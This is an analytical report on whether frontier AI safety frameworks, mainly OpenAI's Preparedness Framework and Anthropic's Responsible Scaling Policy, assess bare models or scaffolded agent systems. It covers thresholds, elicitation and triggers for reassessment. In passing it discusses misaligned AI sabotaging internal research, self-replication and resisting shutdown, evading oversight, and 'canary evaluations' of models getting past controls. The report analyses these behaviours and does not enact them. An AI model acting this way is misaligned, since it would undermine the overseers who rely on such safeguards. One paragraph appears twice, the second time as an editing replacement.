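# Whether frontier AI safety frameworks assess models or systems

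## Models, scaffolds and systems, and where a framework must choose between them

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out when it will test its most capable AI for dangerous abilities, and what it will do if the tests find them. The frameworks address large dangers, most often help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as typically consisting of if-then commitments, in which a company describes a level of ability in advance and promises to take particular measures if an AI reaches it.

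Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, labelled "Beta", is dated December 18 of that year (OpenAI, 2023). Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By December 2025, twelve companies had such a document, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR.

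Most frameworks follow much the same procedure. The company describes a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, and tests whether its AI reaches it. If so, the company adds safeguards, such as training the AI to refuse harmful requests, filtering its output, and guarding it against theft. Then someone with authority decides whether development and release may go ahead. Nine of the twelve companies give conditions for holding back a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

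All of this assumes that everyone knows what "the AI" is. A language model alone takes in text and produces more text. Companies increasingly sell a model inside a program that lets it act, and a test of the model alone may reveal little about the two together, or vice versa.

### One set of weights, two products

Suppose a developer assesses a model under its framework, finds it below every threshold and releases it as a chat assistant. Some months later, the developer leaves the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged but adds a shell, which lets it run commands on a computer. The developer also adds a web browser, access to email, a memory that lasts from one job to the next, and the ability to start copies of itself, then sells the result as an agent. Does the developer have to do a new assessment?

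The bare model is the weights answering prompts, with no tools, memory or surrounding program. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose a similar definition in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, where a model is its trained parameters and their architecture. They screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 policy, standards and technical documents, and found that definitions of "AI model" were sparse and often relied on the definition of "AI system". They count the weights as part of the model but not the system prompt, which is the standing instructions a developer stores with a product. By that rule, everything the developer did in the example happened outside the model.

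The distinction between model and system can determine who is held responsible for an output. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted the developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material. The court held them at fault, as the system's developers, because components outside the underlying model had elicited the output.

The program around the model is the scaffold, or harness. It feeds the model prompts, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results, stores the memory and repeats until the task ends. Sources use the two terms differently. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reserves "harness" for the part that turns the model's outputs into actions and returns the outcomes as inputs, and "scaffold" for the software that gives access to particular tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the words as synonyms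 and says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together. The wider sense of "scaffold" is enough for deciding what to assess.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the same idea a notation. At time t, an agent consists of the model's parameters, θₜ, and the scaffold, Σₜ. What the agent does depends on both together. The scaffold has four parts: the prompts pₜ, the memory mechanisms mₜ, the tools Tₜ and the control logic gₜ, which includes scheduling and safety constraints. In the running example, θ stays fixed while the tools, memory and control logic change, and the prompts almost certainly change too.

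The subscript t also matters, because an agent with lasting memory adds to that memory as it works. The agent a customer has in June is therefore not quite the one the developer tested in March, even if nobody has changed the weights or the code.

A system is the model together with its scaffold, tools, permissions and safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives user interfaces and content filters as examples of the added components. Since a chat window is an interface, even a plain chatbot is a system, and strictly speaking no user ever interacts with a bare model. An agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps and uses tools without a person directing each step.

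Affordances are what a system's setting lets it do, such as use a network, spend money or start copies of itself. Systems with the same tools can have different affordances. Two customers could run identical agents, one with permission to email anybody and the other with permission only to save drafts. A shell may likewise run on a machine with internet access or on an isolated one.

Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full ability during testing. A model may refuse a dangerous request it could fulfil, or fail at a task because the prompt was badly written. Testers therefore try better prompts, fine-tune the model (train it further) so that it stops refusing, or put it in a scaffold.

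So a scaffold can be part of a product and also a tool for testing a model. If the developer in the example had tested its weights with a shell and a browser before the chat release, it would already know a good deal about what the agent can do. Within the terms of the debate, this is the best reason I can find for thinking that assessing the model might be enough.

*[This replaces the last paragraph.]* So a scaffold can be part of a product and also an instrument for testing a model. That is a strong reason to think that assessing the model might suffice. If the developer in the example had tested its weights with a shell and a browser before the chat release, it would already know a good deal about what the agent can do.

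A test of the bare model supports conclusions about an agent built on it only if the model's responses show how the agent will behave. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls this assumption "scaffold-generalization". It holds only if behaviour stays the same despite differences in inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. The agent in the example reads email from strangers, issues commands where the chat assistant wrote prose, and has to work with the results of its own earlier steps. The paper describes its case against the assumption as preliminary and the question as still open. Much of the objection also does not apply to a capability test run inside a good scaffold, though such a test may still miss how the agent behaves with real permissions.

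### Four points that settle the unit of assessment

The unit of assessment is the thing a framework judges. A company can choose a different unit at each of four points: what triggers an assessment, whose ability the threshold describes, the conditions under which testing is done, and what the safeguards and the final decision cover. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* collects wordings from other companies and from regulators that show how much these choices can vary.

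The choice between model and system affects what triggers a new assessment. Amazon commits to re-evaluating deployed models before major updates that "could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities". It is arguable whether the running example qualifies, because a shell clearly adds to what the product can do, but perhaps not to anything "underlying". Microsoft partly avoids this difficulty by repeating a preliminary assessment at least every six months to catch progress from fine-tuning and tooling. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows triggers for lighter testing to be defined by affordances, so access to email could count by itself. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. If the definition that Sun and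 colleagues propose applied to that phrase, a model with unchanged weights would not count as modified.

A threshold has to specify what it applies to, such as a model or a model with tools. Microsoft's threshold for weapons concerns "a model's ability" to help an actor develop and deploy them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses "model" in some thresholds and "tool-augmented model" in another. In September 2026, OpenAI rated its model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* explained the rating by what the model can do "with the right tools and access", which is the ability of a model with tools, even though the wording refers only to the model. When a threshold covers this kind of ability, a low score for the model without tools cannot show that the model is safely below the threshold.

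Seven of the twelve companies commit to eliciting full capability when they test. Microsoft's commitment allows for a multi-agent setup and for connecting the model to whichever tools and plugins maximise its performance. Meta prepares the model for testing by considering the tools and scaffolding that a particular attacker might use. Both approaches go well beyond testing the bare model, but neither quite tests the developer's own product, which has its own permissions and customers and may go wrong with no attacker involved.

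Safeguards also divide between the model and the system. Amazon lists both alignment training, which changes the weights, and moderation of inputs and outputs, which does not. Someone who steals the weights gets the effects of the training but not the moderation, which is why companies protect the weights separately from the product. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, restricts deployment if it cannot reach the necessary level of deployment safeguards, and pauses further capabilities development if it cannot reach the necessary level of security. In the final decision, Meta applies its most serious risk level where it cannot mitigate a risk "in the proposed deployment context". Such a judgement about a chat assistant does not obviously apply to an agent.

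A company can reasonably use "model" in one part of its framework and "system" in another. It might describe a danger as an ability of the model, test for it in the strongest scaffold available, and judge the safeguards in the product as sold. This becomes a problem if the condition that triggers an assessment is narrower than what the assessment covers. If only a new model triggers testing, for example, the company may have excellent rules for testing systems but never apply them to a new system built on an existing model.

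### The same weights on both sides of a threshold

Suppose a framework sets its threshold at 50% of a set of test tasks, and a model solves 35% of them on its own and 60% in a good scaffold. The table shows the running example under three possible rules, assuming for simplicity that the chat assistant performs like the bare model and the agent like the model in the good scaffold.

| Rule (all scores invented) | Chat assistant | Agent, months later |
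|---|---|---|
| Test the bare model whenever the weights are new | Scores 35%; needs no extra safeguards | No new test, though the agent would score 60% |
| Test the model in a good scaffold whenever the weights are new | Scores 60%; needs safeguards before release | No new test; the earlier safeguards carry over, whether or not they suit an agent |
| Test each product as sold | Scores 35%; needs no extra safeguards | Scores 60%; needs safeguards before sale |

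Testing only the bare model has the most obvious flaw, because a developer can keep every promise and still sell a product that exceeds its own threshold without the required safeguards.

Testing each product as sold looks best in the table only because the table leaves out everyone except the developer. Customers who can access the chat model through a programming interface, or anyone who steals its weights, can write their own scaffolds and reach 60% months before the developer's agent exists.

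Testing new weights in a good scaffold catches both cases, but it means putting safeguards on a chat assistant against an ability that it does not show in the chat window. The rule also depends on the scaffold that the testers had. If a better one appears a year later, the 60% is out of date. If the tests included a shell and a browser but no email and no copying, the score does not measure what a hundred copies with email accounts could do.

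Even the 35% depends on a choice about how to count repeated attempts. Anthropic distinguishes the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds from the chance that all k succeed. Suppose that attempts are independent and that the bare model has a 35% chance of success on every attempt at every task. With three attempts, it solves a task at least once with probability 1 − 0.65³, or about 73%, which is well over the threshold without any tools. The scaffolded model, at 60% per attempt, succeeds on all three attempts with probability 0.6³, or about 22%.

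Assuming that attempts are independent tends to overstate the benefit of retries, because a model that solves the same 35% of tasks every time gains nothing from them. Retries also help only if something can tell a success from a failure, as a scaffold can when it runs the code, returns the error and prompts the model to try again. The chance of at least one success is the relevant figure for an attacker who needs one working exploit and loses little by failing.

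## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, the latest update, on April 15, 2025. The framework combines two of the rules in the table above: OpenAI tests models in the best scaffolds available, and it judges safeguards separately for each deployment. How well this works for an agent built on old weights depends mostly on the clause on when an assessment starts.

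OpenAI tracks three areas of capability most closely: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A capability is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability also requires them during development.

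The assessment produces a Capabilities Report on the test results and a Safeguards Report on the protections. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews both and makes recommendations. The company's top leadership makes the final decision.

### What starts an assessment

The framework applies to "any new or updated deployment" that meets two conditions. The deployment must have a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, and no existing Safeguards Report may already address the risks that go with that threshold. Because the clause starts from deployments, it can apply to a new product even if the weights are old. OpenAI gives four examples of what it calls covered deployments:

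- every frontier model that it plans to release externally, such as o1 or o3;
- any agentic system that represents "a substantial increase in the capability frontier", including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use;
- any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model, such as fine-tuning access, released weights or "significant new features", if the change means that the old Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applies;
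- incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) with unexpectedly significant increases in capability.

The example about agentic systems seems directly relevant to this report's question, but its meaning depends on the term "capability frontier", which OpenAI does not define. The term could refer to the best that any company's products can do, the best that OpenAI's own products can do, or the best that the underlying model has done in testing. On the last reading, hardly any agent built on an existing model would count, because the testers should already have tried the model in the best scaffolds they could find.

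An agent can have new affordances without being more capable. For example, permission to email anybody may not raise its score on any test. The framework would cover such an agent only under the example about deployment conditions, which requires the new feature to be significant and to undermine an old report. Somebody therefore has to compare the old report with the new product to know whether the framework applies. That is not much work, but OpenAI does not say who must do it or when.

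OpenAI assessed agent products in their own right when it wrote the clause. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's post announcing version 2, lists launches for which the company had published Preparedness findings. The list includes Operator, an agent that used a web browser, and deep research, which searched the web and wrote reports, alongside models such as GPT-4o and o1.

The example about unexpected increases has a circular look, because a developer usually learns of an unexpected increase by testing for it. A footnote makes the default clearer. When OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantises a model that it previously found to be below High, the result will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. (To quantise a model is to store its weights at lower precision, which makes it cheaper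 to run.)

The footnote covers changes to the weights but not to the scaffold. OpenAI could argue that if it gives altered weights the benefit of the doubt, it has even more reason to do so for unaltered weights, but this argument is weak. Distilled and quantised models are meant to do roughly what the original does at lower cost, whereas a developer adds a shell and a browser so that the product can do more.

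The Safety Advisory Group has the final say "in cases of ambiguity about whether a model is covered". The chair makes any final decisions the group needs. The group's independence is limited because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and can act without its participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

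OpenAI promises to publish its Preparedness results for "major deployments", but it does not promise to publish a finding that a product falls outside the framework. An outsider who sees an agent launched without a new assessment therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI considered the agent and excluded it or never considered it.

### Whose ability the thresholds describe

Most of the thresholds refer to "the model", but two of the Critical thresholds mention tools. In the table, a zero-day exploit is an attack on a software flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

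| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | "The model" can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | "The model" can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or "can be connected to tools and equipment" to make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | "The model" removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets | "A tool-augmented model" can develop zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or a "model" can devise and carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal |
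| AI self-improvement | "The model's impact" matches giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant | "The model" can fully automate AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or a sustained fivefold speed-up over 2024 |

In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, "the model" can include tools even where OpenAI did not write "tool-augmented". The High threshold for cybersecurity makes sense only for a model with some means of acting, because a model that only produces text cannot carry out an attack from start to finish. OpenAI's testing rules, which call for the best available scaffolds, also apply to every area.

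In its later writing, OpenAI seems to regard "model" and "tool-augmented model" as equivalent. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restates the Critical threshold for "a model" and leaves out "tool-augmented". *Path to Astra*, published three weeks later, does the same, although it mentions tools and access. Yet a related framework from May 2026 still uses "tool-augmented model".

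Training has made it harder to distinguish a model from a system. In the first system card (a report on a model's testing and safeguards) under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI described models that use tools while reasoning, for example to search the web or analyse data with Python. A test without those tools measures such a model under conditions its developer did not build it for.

The self-improvement thresholds concern how much a model speeds up OpenAI's researchers, which depends on how many copies they can run, how much computing power they have and how well their tools fit the work. The same weights could reach High at OpenAI and make little difference in a small university laboratory. One of the two tests for Critical is whether a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustainably for several months. That test measures the pace of the whole research organisation,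 of which the model is one part.

The framework sets no thresholds for some of the abilities that matter most in agents. The 2023 version tracked "Model Autonomy". In version 2, OpenAI kept self-improvement as a tracked area and moved two other parts of autonomy to a list of Research Categories, which it studies without setting High or Critical levels. Long-range Autonomy is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Autonomous Replication and Adaptation is the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. OpenAI explained that its threat models (its accounts of how each ability could lead to severe harm) were not yet mature enough.

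An agent could become much better at working alone for days without crossing any threshold in the framework. Long-range Autonomy matters mainly when a model is already High or Critical in a tracked area. OpenAI then requires a report on safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model itself causing harm that nobody asked for.

### Testing the model, safeguarding the deployment

OpenAI tests for the full capability an attacker could extract from a model it is considering deploying. Testers use the most capable system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". They adjust their effort to the access outsiders will have, so they fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. One of the biological evaluations also covers how well a system can use relevant tools, for example to order precursor materials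 over the internet.

Like Meta, OpenAI therefore tests a system that an attacker might build rather than its own product. The result is more useful for estimating the upper range of the model's ability than for predicting whether an agent that reads a customer's email will do something harmful by mistake.

OpenAI treats any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and elicitation keep improving. It promises to account for this uncertainty, watch for new techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed", but it gives no safety margin or date for retesting. The clause that triggers an assessment requires a "new or updated deployment". If outsiders build a much better scaffold for a model that OpenAI released last year, the model's effective ability rises without such a deployment, and retesting would depend on OpenAI's general promise to keep watch.

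For most launches, OpenAI relies on automated tests that it can run often. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests a deployment may have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group can then ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. The group considers the scores in making its judgement but does not have to follow them.

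The framework clearly assesses safeguards by deployment. Staff identify the ways severe harm could occur "in the proposed deployment", choose safeguards for each, and decide how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what minimum level it must meet. The Safeguards Report then estimates the remaining risk. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards and thinks most deployments will need few new ones.

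The report can be based on several types of claim. Some concern the weights, such as the claim that the model reliably refuses harmful requests or consistently applies human values in new situations. Others concern the system around the model: that monitors catch misuse in time, that only trustworthy users get access, or that people and other AIs oversee what an agent does.

The claim that OpenAI calls System Architecture is the most relevant to the difference between a chat assistant and an agent. The developer argues that a misaligned model could not do the harm because the system gives it no means to do so. The safeguards include limits on internet access, tools, credentials and lasting memory. OpenAI proposes checking these safeguards by having testers attack them and by running "canary evaluations", in which a model tries to get past simpler versions of the real controls.

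A developer can remove a safeguard of this kind without changing the model's weights. If a chat assistant is acceptably safe because it has no shell and no memory, that argument no longer holds once the developer adds them. The old Safeguards Report would no longer reasonably apply, and the developer would need a new assessment under the example about changed deployment conditions. This is the part of version 2 that deals best with agents. Its one large limitation is that a model below every threshold may never have had a Safeguards Report.

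### Covered systems, covered models and covered deployments

OpenAI explains "covered deployment" with a rule and examples, but uses "covered models" and "covered systems" without defining them. Every covered model must go through the automated tests before deployment. Those tests show whether a covered system has reached a threshold, and any covered system that has must have safeguards. When a new model comes out in a new product, all of these terms refer to the same launch, so the variation doesn't matter. For an agent built on old weights, the choice of term can change the result in two places.

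The meaning of "covered model" affects OpenAI's duty to test. Suppose everyone agrees that the new agent is a covered deployment. If the "covered model" is the set of weights, OpenAI has already tested it and can resubmit the old Capabilities Report. If it is the thing OpenAI is about to deploy, the company has to run new tests. The literal wording allows either reading, but the second makes more sense of the framework, since there would be little point in naming agentic systems as covered deployments if nobody then had to test them.

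The meaning of "system" also affects the duty to have safeguards. A model might reach the High threshold in a strong scaffold but be released only as a chat assistant with no tools. If the "system" is the product as sold, one could argue that it has not reached High and needs no safeguards. OpenAI's testing rules weigh against this reading, because they have testers look for what an attacker could extract from the model. But the same rules let testers adjust to the expected level of access, and a developer in a hurry could use this to justify weaker tests for a product with only a chat window.

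The Safety Advisory Group has the power to resolve doubts about whether "a model" is covered. With an agent, the model may be clearly covered and only the product in doubt, so a smaller ambiguity is whether the group's power extends to such cases. This matters little in practice, because the group would almost certainly take up the question and the leadership can overrule it either way.

### The 2023 version and the Frontier Governance Framework

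In the December 2023 version, OpenAI tied testing more closely to training. It promised to run evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute measures training effort, counting better algorithms as well as more computing power. On a generous reading, a new scaffold could fall under "any non-trivial change", but the only concrete triggers were the increase in effective compute and a major algorithmic breakthrough.

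Version 2 has no compute trigger. The likely reason, given in OpenAI's announcement, is that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A compute trigger would miss such improvements and any new scaffold. The move to deployments made the framework better suited to agents.

OpenAI also changed how it connects capability with safeguards. In 2023 it scored a model's risk before and after safeguards, and would release the model only if the second score was Medium or lower. In the change log for version 2, OpenAI calls rerunning capability evaluations on a safeguarded model a "flawed approach". It now assesses what the model can do separately from how well each safeguard works in the deployment, so one document can sensibly have two units of assessment.

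In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements. It applies to "covered models" that OpenAI has deployed externally, and in some cases to internal use where a model might evade oversight. The laws define a covered model partly by computing power, a criterion the Preparedness Framework does not use. The newer document has no counterpart to the Preparedness Framework's clause on agentic systems. An agent used only by OpenAI's staff could therefore be a covered deployment under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework because of its capability, while the newer document would apply only through the agent's underlying model, and only where that model might evade oversight.

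The newer document does account for systems to some extent. For models that fall under the European rules, OpenAI will update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to think that the case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined, for example because the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". A new agent product could do this with no change in the weights. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, so a reviewer who looked only at unchanged weights could decide against an update.

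OpenAI thinks that harmful manipulation, such as the use of models in influence operations, may be best addressed by system-level measures, such as monitoring after release, "rather than model evaluations before deployment". The argument is plausible for influence operations, which depend heavily on who is using the model and at what scale. It is unclear why OpenAI does not extend it to more of what agents do.

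### Outside criticism

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published soon after version 2 of the framework, praised the new version's more sensible structure and its attention to misalignment during internal use. It also argued that the framework is not much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards generally leave out how much assurance OpenAI needs, and "sufficiently minimize" could mean almost anything.

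OpenAI can reply that it does set a minimum level of effectiveness for each safeguard, and that one figure could not suit every deployment. The same monitor might be good enough for a chat assistant but far too slow for an agent with a shell. This is a fair reason to vary the safeguards, but a less convincing reason to leave the acceptable risk open, since OpenAI could set a maximum chance of severe harm and choose different safeguards to meet it in each product.

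The same critique expressed particular concern about the cybersecurity thresholds. These matter because cybersecurity is the only area in which High capability by itself requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. For self-improvement, the table of thresholds lists only security controls at High. An internal research agent that stayed below High in cybersecurity could therefore greatly speed up OpenAI's work while being subject to lighter requirements than one might expect. The separate rule on Long-range Autonomy still calls for a misalignment report, which weakens the criticism.

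*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected to the loss of the Low and Medium levels, which had helped people compare models. OpenAI states in the change log that those levels played no part in operating the framework. That is reasonable if the only purpose of a level is to trigger a safeguard. But when an agent runs on old weights, a finer scale could also show that a new scaffold had moved the model from Low to Medium, and so that the next scaffold deserved a closer look. With only High and Critical, both results are classed as "below High".

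The critique also faulted OpenAI for dropping "unknown unknowns" as a threat category. Under Version 2, OpenAI tracks only risks it can identify and measure, and adds new ones as it learns about them. This makes the tests clearer, but somebody has to recognise a danger that arises from an unusual combination of tools and permissions before the framework can address it.

An older criticism has had more effect. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a response to the 2023 version, argued that developers must assume others will get more out of a model than the developers themselves can demonstrate, and should set their thresholds accordingly. OpenAI accepted the premise by calling its results a lower bound. Version 2 still has no stated margin, but in the Frontier Governance Framework OpenAI reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without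 direct evidence. This allows for future scaffolds, provided OpenAI checks whether it can still rule out a crossing when a new scaffold arrives.

### Whether a version 3 exists

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor to version 2. It had promised to review and potentially update the framework at least once a year. When the Frontier Governance Framework came out on May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

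On August 18, after security incidents and early warnings about Astra, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI promised a framework that would bring safeguards together across training and deployment and better reflect future models "and the environments in which they operate". The mention of environments suggests more attention to systems, but OpenAI gave no draft of a new coverage clause.

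The posts since then do not include one either. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". If it does, the training run, including its tools, network access and monitoring, will also become a unit of assessment. It is unclear whether the new framework would be part of the Preparedness Framework or a separate document.

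None of the nine posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from October 7 to November 9 is a new Preparedness Framework. On November 18, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes safeguards during research, internal deployment and external deployment. It is organised by stages in a model's life, which fits the direction OpenAI announced in August.

The delay matters because OpenAI said in version 2 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on September 1, 2026, apparently without that update in place. For now, version 2 is the text to apply.

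### The running example under version 2

If the developer in the running example were OpenAI, the agent built on the chat assistant's weights would clearly be a new deployment, but whether it would be a covered deployment would depend on what the first assessment found.

If the best scaffold had brought the model to 60% in the first round of tests, above the invented threshold of 50%, OpenAI should have rated it as High before the chat release. The example could not then have begun as described. The chat assistant would have needed safeguards and a Safeguards Report. If that report relied on the assistant having no tools, the agent would make it obsolete and OpenAI would have to write another. If it relied on refusals and monitoring, OpenAI might argue that it still applied, but someone would have to check that both worked when the model issued commands as well as when it answered questions.

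Suppose the model had scored only 45% in the best scaffold available at the time. It would have been below the 50% threshold, and OpenAI would not have written a Safeguards Report for this risk. By OpenAI's own account, the 45% is a lower bound, and the product team has since had months to build a better scaffold. The agent has a plausible chance of passing 50%, so the framework should apply and OpenAI should test again. If the model had scored 10%, it would be hard to call that chance plausible, and OpenAI could sell the agent based on the old report with only a slightly loose reading of the framework.

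The added email access and copying matter under the framework only if they bring the agent closer to one of the thresholds or make the old report unreliable. A hundred copies might meet one of these conditions, for instance if each made a separate attempt at the same exploit. Sending a customer's private files to the wrong address would not, because the harm is far below the level that OpenAI set out to prevent. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group would have to decide whether the framework applied before anyone had tested the agent.

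## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties assessment mainly to models, whereas OpenAI ties it to deployments. The policy also ties assessment to a schedule, so a model can be reassessed when only its scaffold has changed. Version 3.4, apparently the latest, took effect on July 8, 2026. In it, Anthropic defines one threshold partly by how an organisation uses its AI, so a model can cross that threshold without becoming more capable.

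### Safety levels and the six-month clock

Anthropic built the first version of the policy around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Each level paired a degree of model capability with the protections required at that level. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. At first, "ASL" could refer either to a model or to a set of safeguards. From version 2.0, in October 2024, it referred only to safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined which safeguards a model needed.

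Under the ASL-3 standard, the same model could require different safeguards depending on how it was deployed. A product open to the general public had to withstand intensive attacks by testers. For internal use and for sufficiently trusted users, Anthropic instead required both access controls and monitoring.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last text of this kind. It required a comprehensive assessment of a model when effective compute had grown fourfold since the last assessment, or when six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), this rule dates from version 2.0; the interval had previously been three months. Anthropic counted the six months in calendar time because it had no good measure of how much such improvements add.

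The six-month deadline is crude, but it suits scaffolds well. The compute trigger misses a new scaffold, as OpenAI's did in 2023. After six months, testers have to retest the old weights with current methods, whether or not anyone has noticed an improvement. In the running example, a model that scored 45% with the best scaffold in March might score 60% with the best scaffold in September, which is over the 50% threshold.

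This works only if the testers use the better scaffold. Version 2.2 had them consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. An earlier, more specific rule set aside 1% of compute for elicitation, but Anthropic dropped it after finding that specific methods can go out of date.

Anthropic did not always meet its own testing standard. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers sample several answers and keep the best. One round of evaluations also finished three days late. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal and lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months so that teams would not rush their elicitation. Each test could then use better methods, but a new scaffold might go untested for longer.

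By May 2025, Anthropic was also concerned about AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, a danger that depends heavily on access. Anthropic explained that the threat at one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, came mostly from such sabotage rather than from theft of the weights. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. But it was finding the threshold increasingly hard to rule out with confidence, and it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

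### Reports in place of levels

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the earlier structure. Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

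Anthropic also concluded that it could not specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which controls would then be enough. For future capabilities, it now asks developers for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. Such an argument is close to a safety case, and it can include facts about a system that no test of the weights would reveal.

Anthropic makes its own case in Risk Reports, which it promises to publish every three to six months. The reports cover capabilities, safeguards and the overall level of risk. Unlike system cards, they do not accompany each new model.

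### Thresholds defined by use

Anthropic lists its four thresholds in a table under the heading "Capability or usage threshold". It refers to "AI systems" in all four, though it uses "model" in some of the details.

| Threshold in version 3.4 | What it describes | What could cross it with the weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | A scaffold that brings out more ability |
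| Novel chemical or biological weapons | AI that lets a well-resourced team do without one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | A scaffold that brings out more ability |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | AI that is "highly relied on", has extensive access to sensitive assets, and has moderate capacity for autonomy and subterfuge | Heavier reliance or wider access |
| Automated research and development | AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress | Better research tools, more copies or wider use |

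The threshold for misaligned AI requires some ability, because a system that cannot act on its own or hide what it is doing could do little sabotage. The other two conditions concern how the system is used, so the same weights could be well below the threshold in a shop's customer service chat and above it in a program that trains Anthropic's next model. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside major AI companies, where an AI might tamper with its successors or with the evidence about their safety. It may later apply to governments.

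A customer could therefore take a model across this threshold without Anthropic doing anything, and possibly without Anthropic knowing. For example, a ministry could give an agent access to its most sensitive files and come to depend on its advice while the weights and the product stayed the same.

The threshold for automated research has moved from a model's ability towards observed results. In version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Version 3.4 gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of employing them. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

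Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and three times better algorithms, for a ninefold total gain (3 × 3). Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a year at double the rate would bring a gain of about 81 times rather than 18.

Anthropic compares progress with both the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and the rate it would otherwise expect. Suppose other obstacles would have cut the yearly gain to a factor of 3, and AI tools brought it back up to 9. Since 9 = 3², the tools would have doubled the rate of progress, yet Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. It explains that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration, which a steady overall rate gives no strong reason to expect. This is sensible for forecasting, but it makes the result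 depend on much more than the model and its scaffold.

### What brings a model into a report

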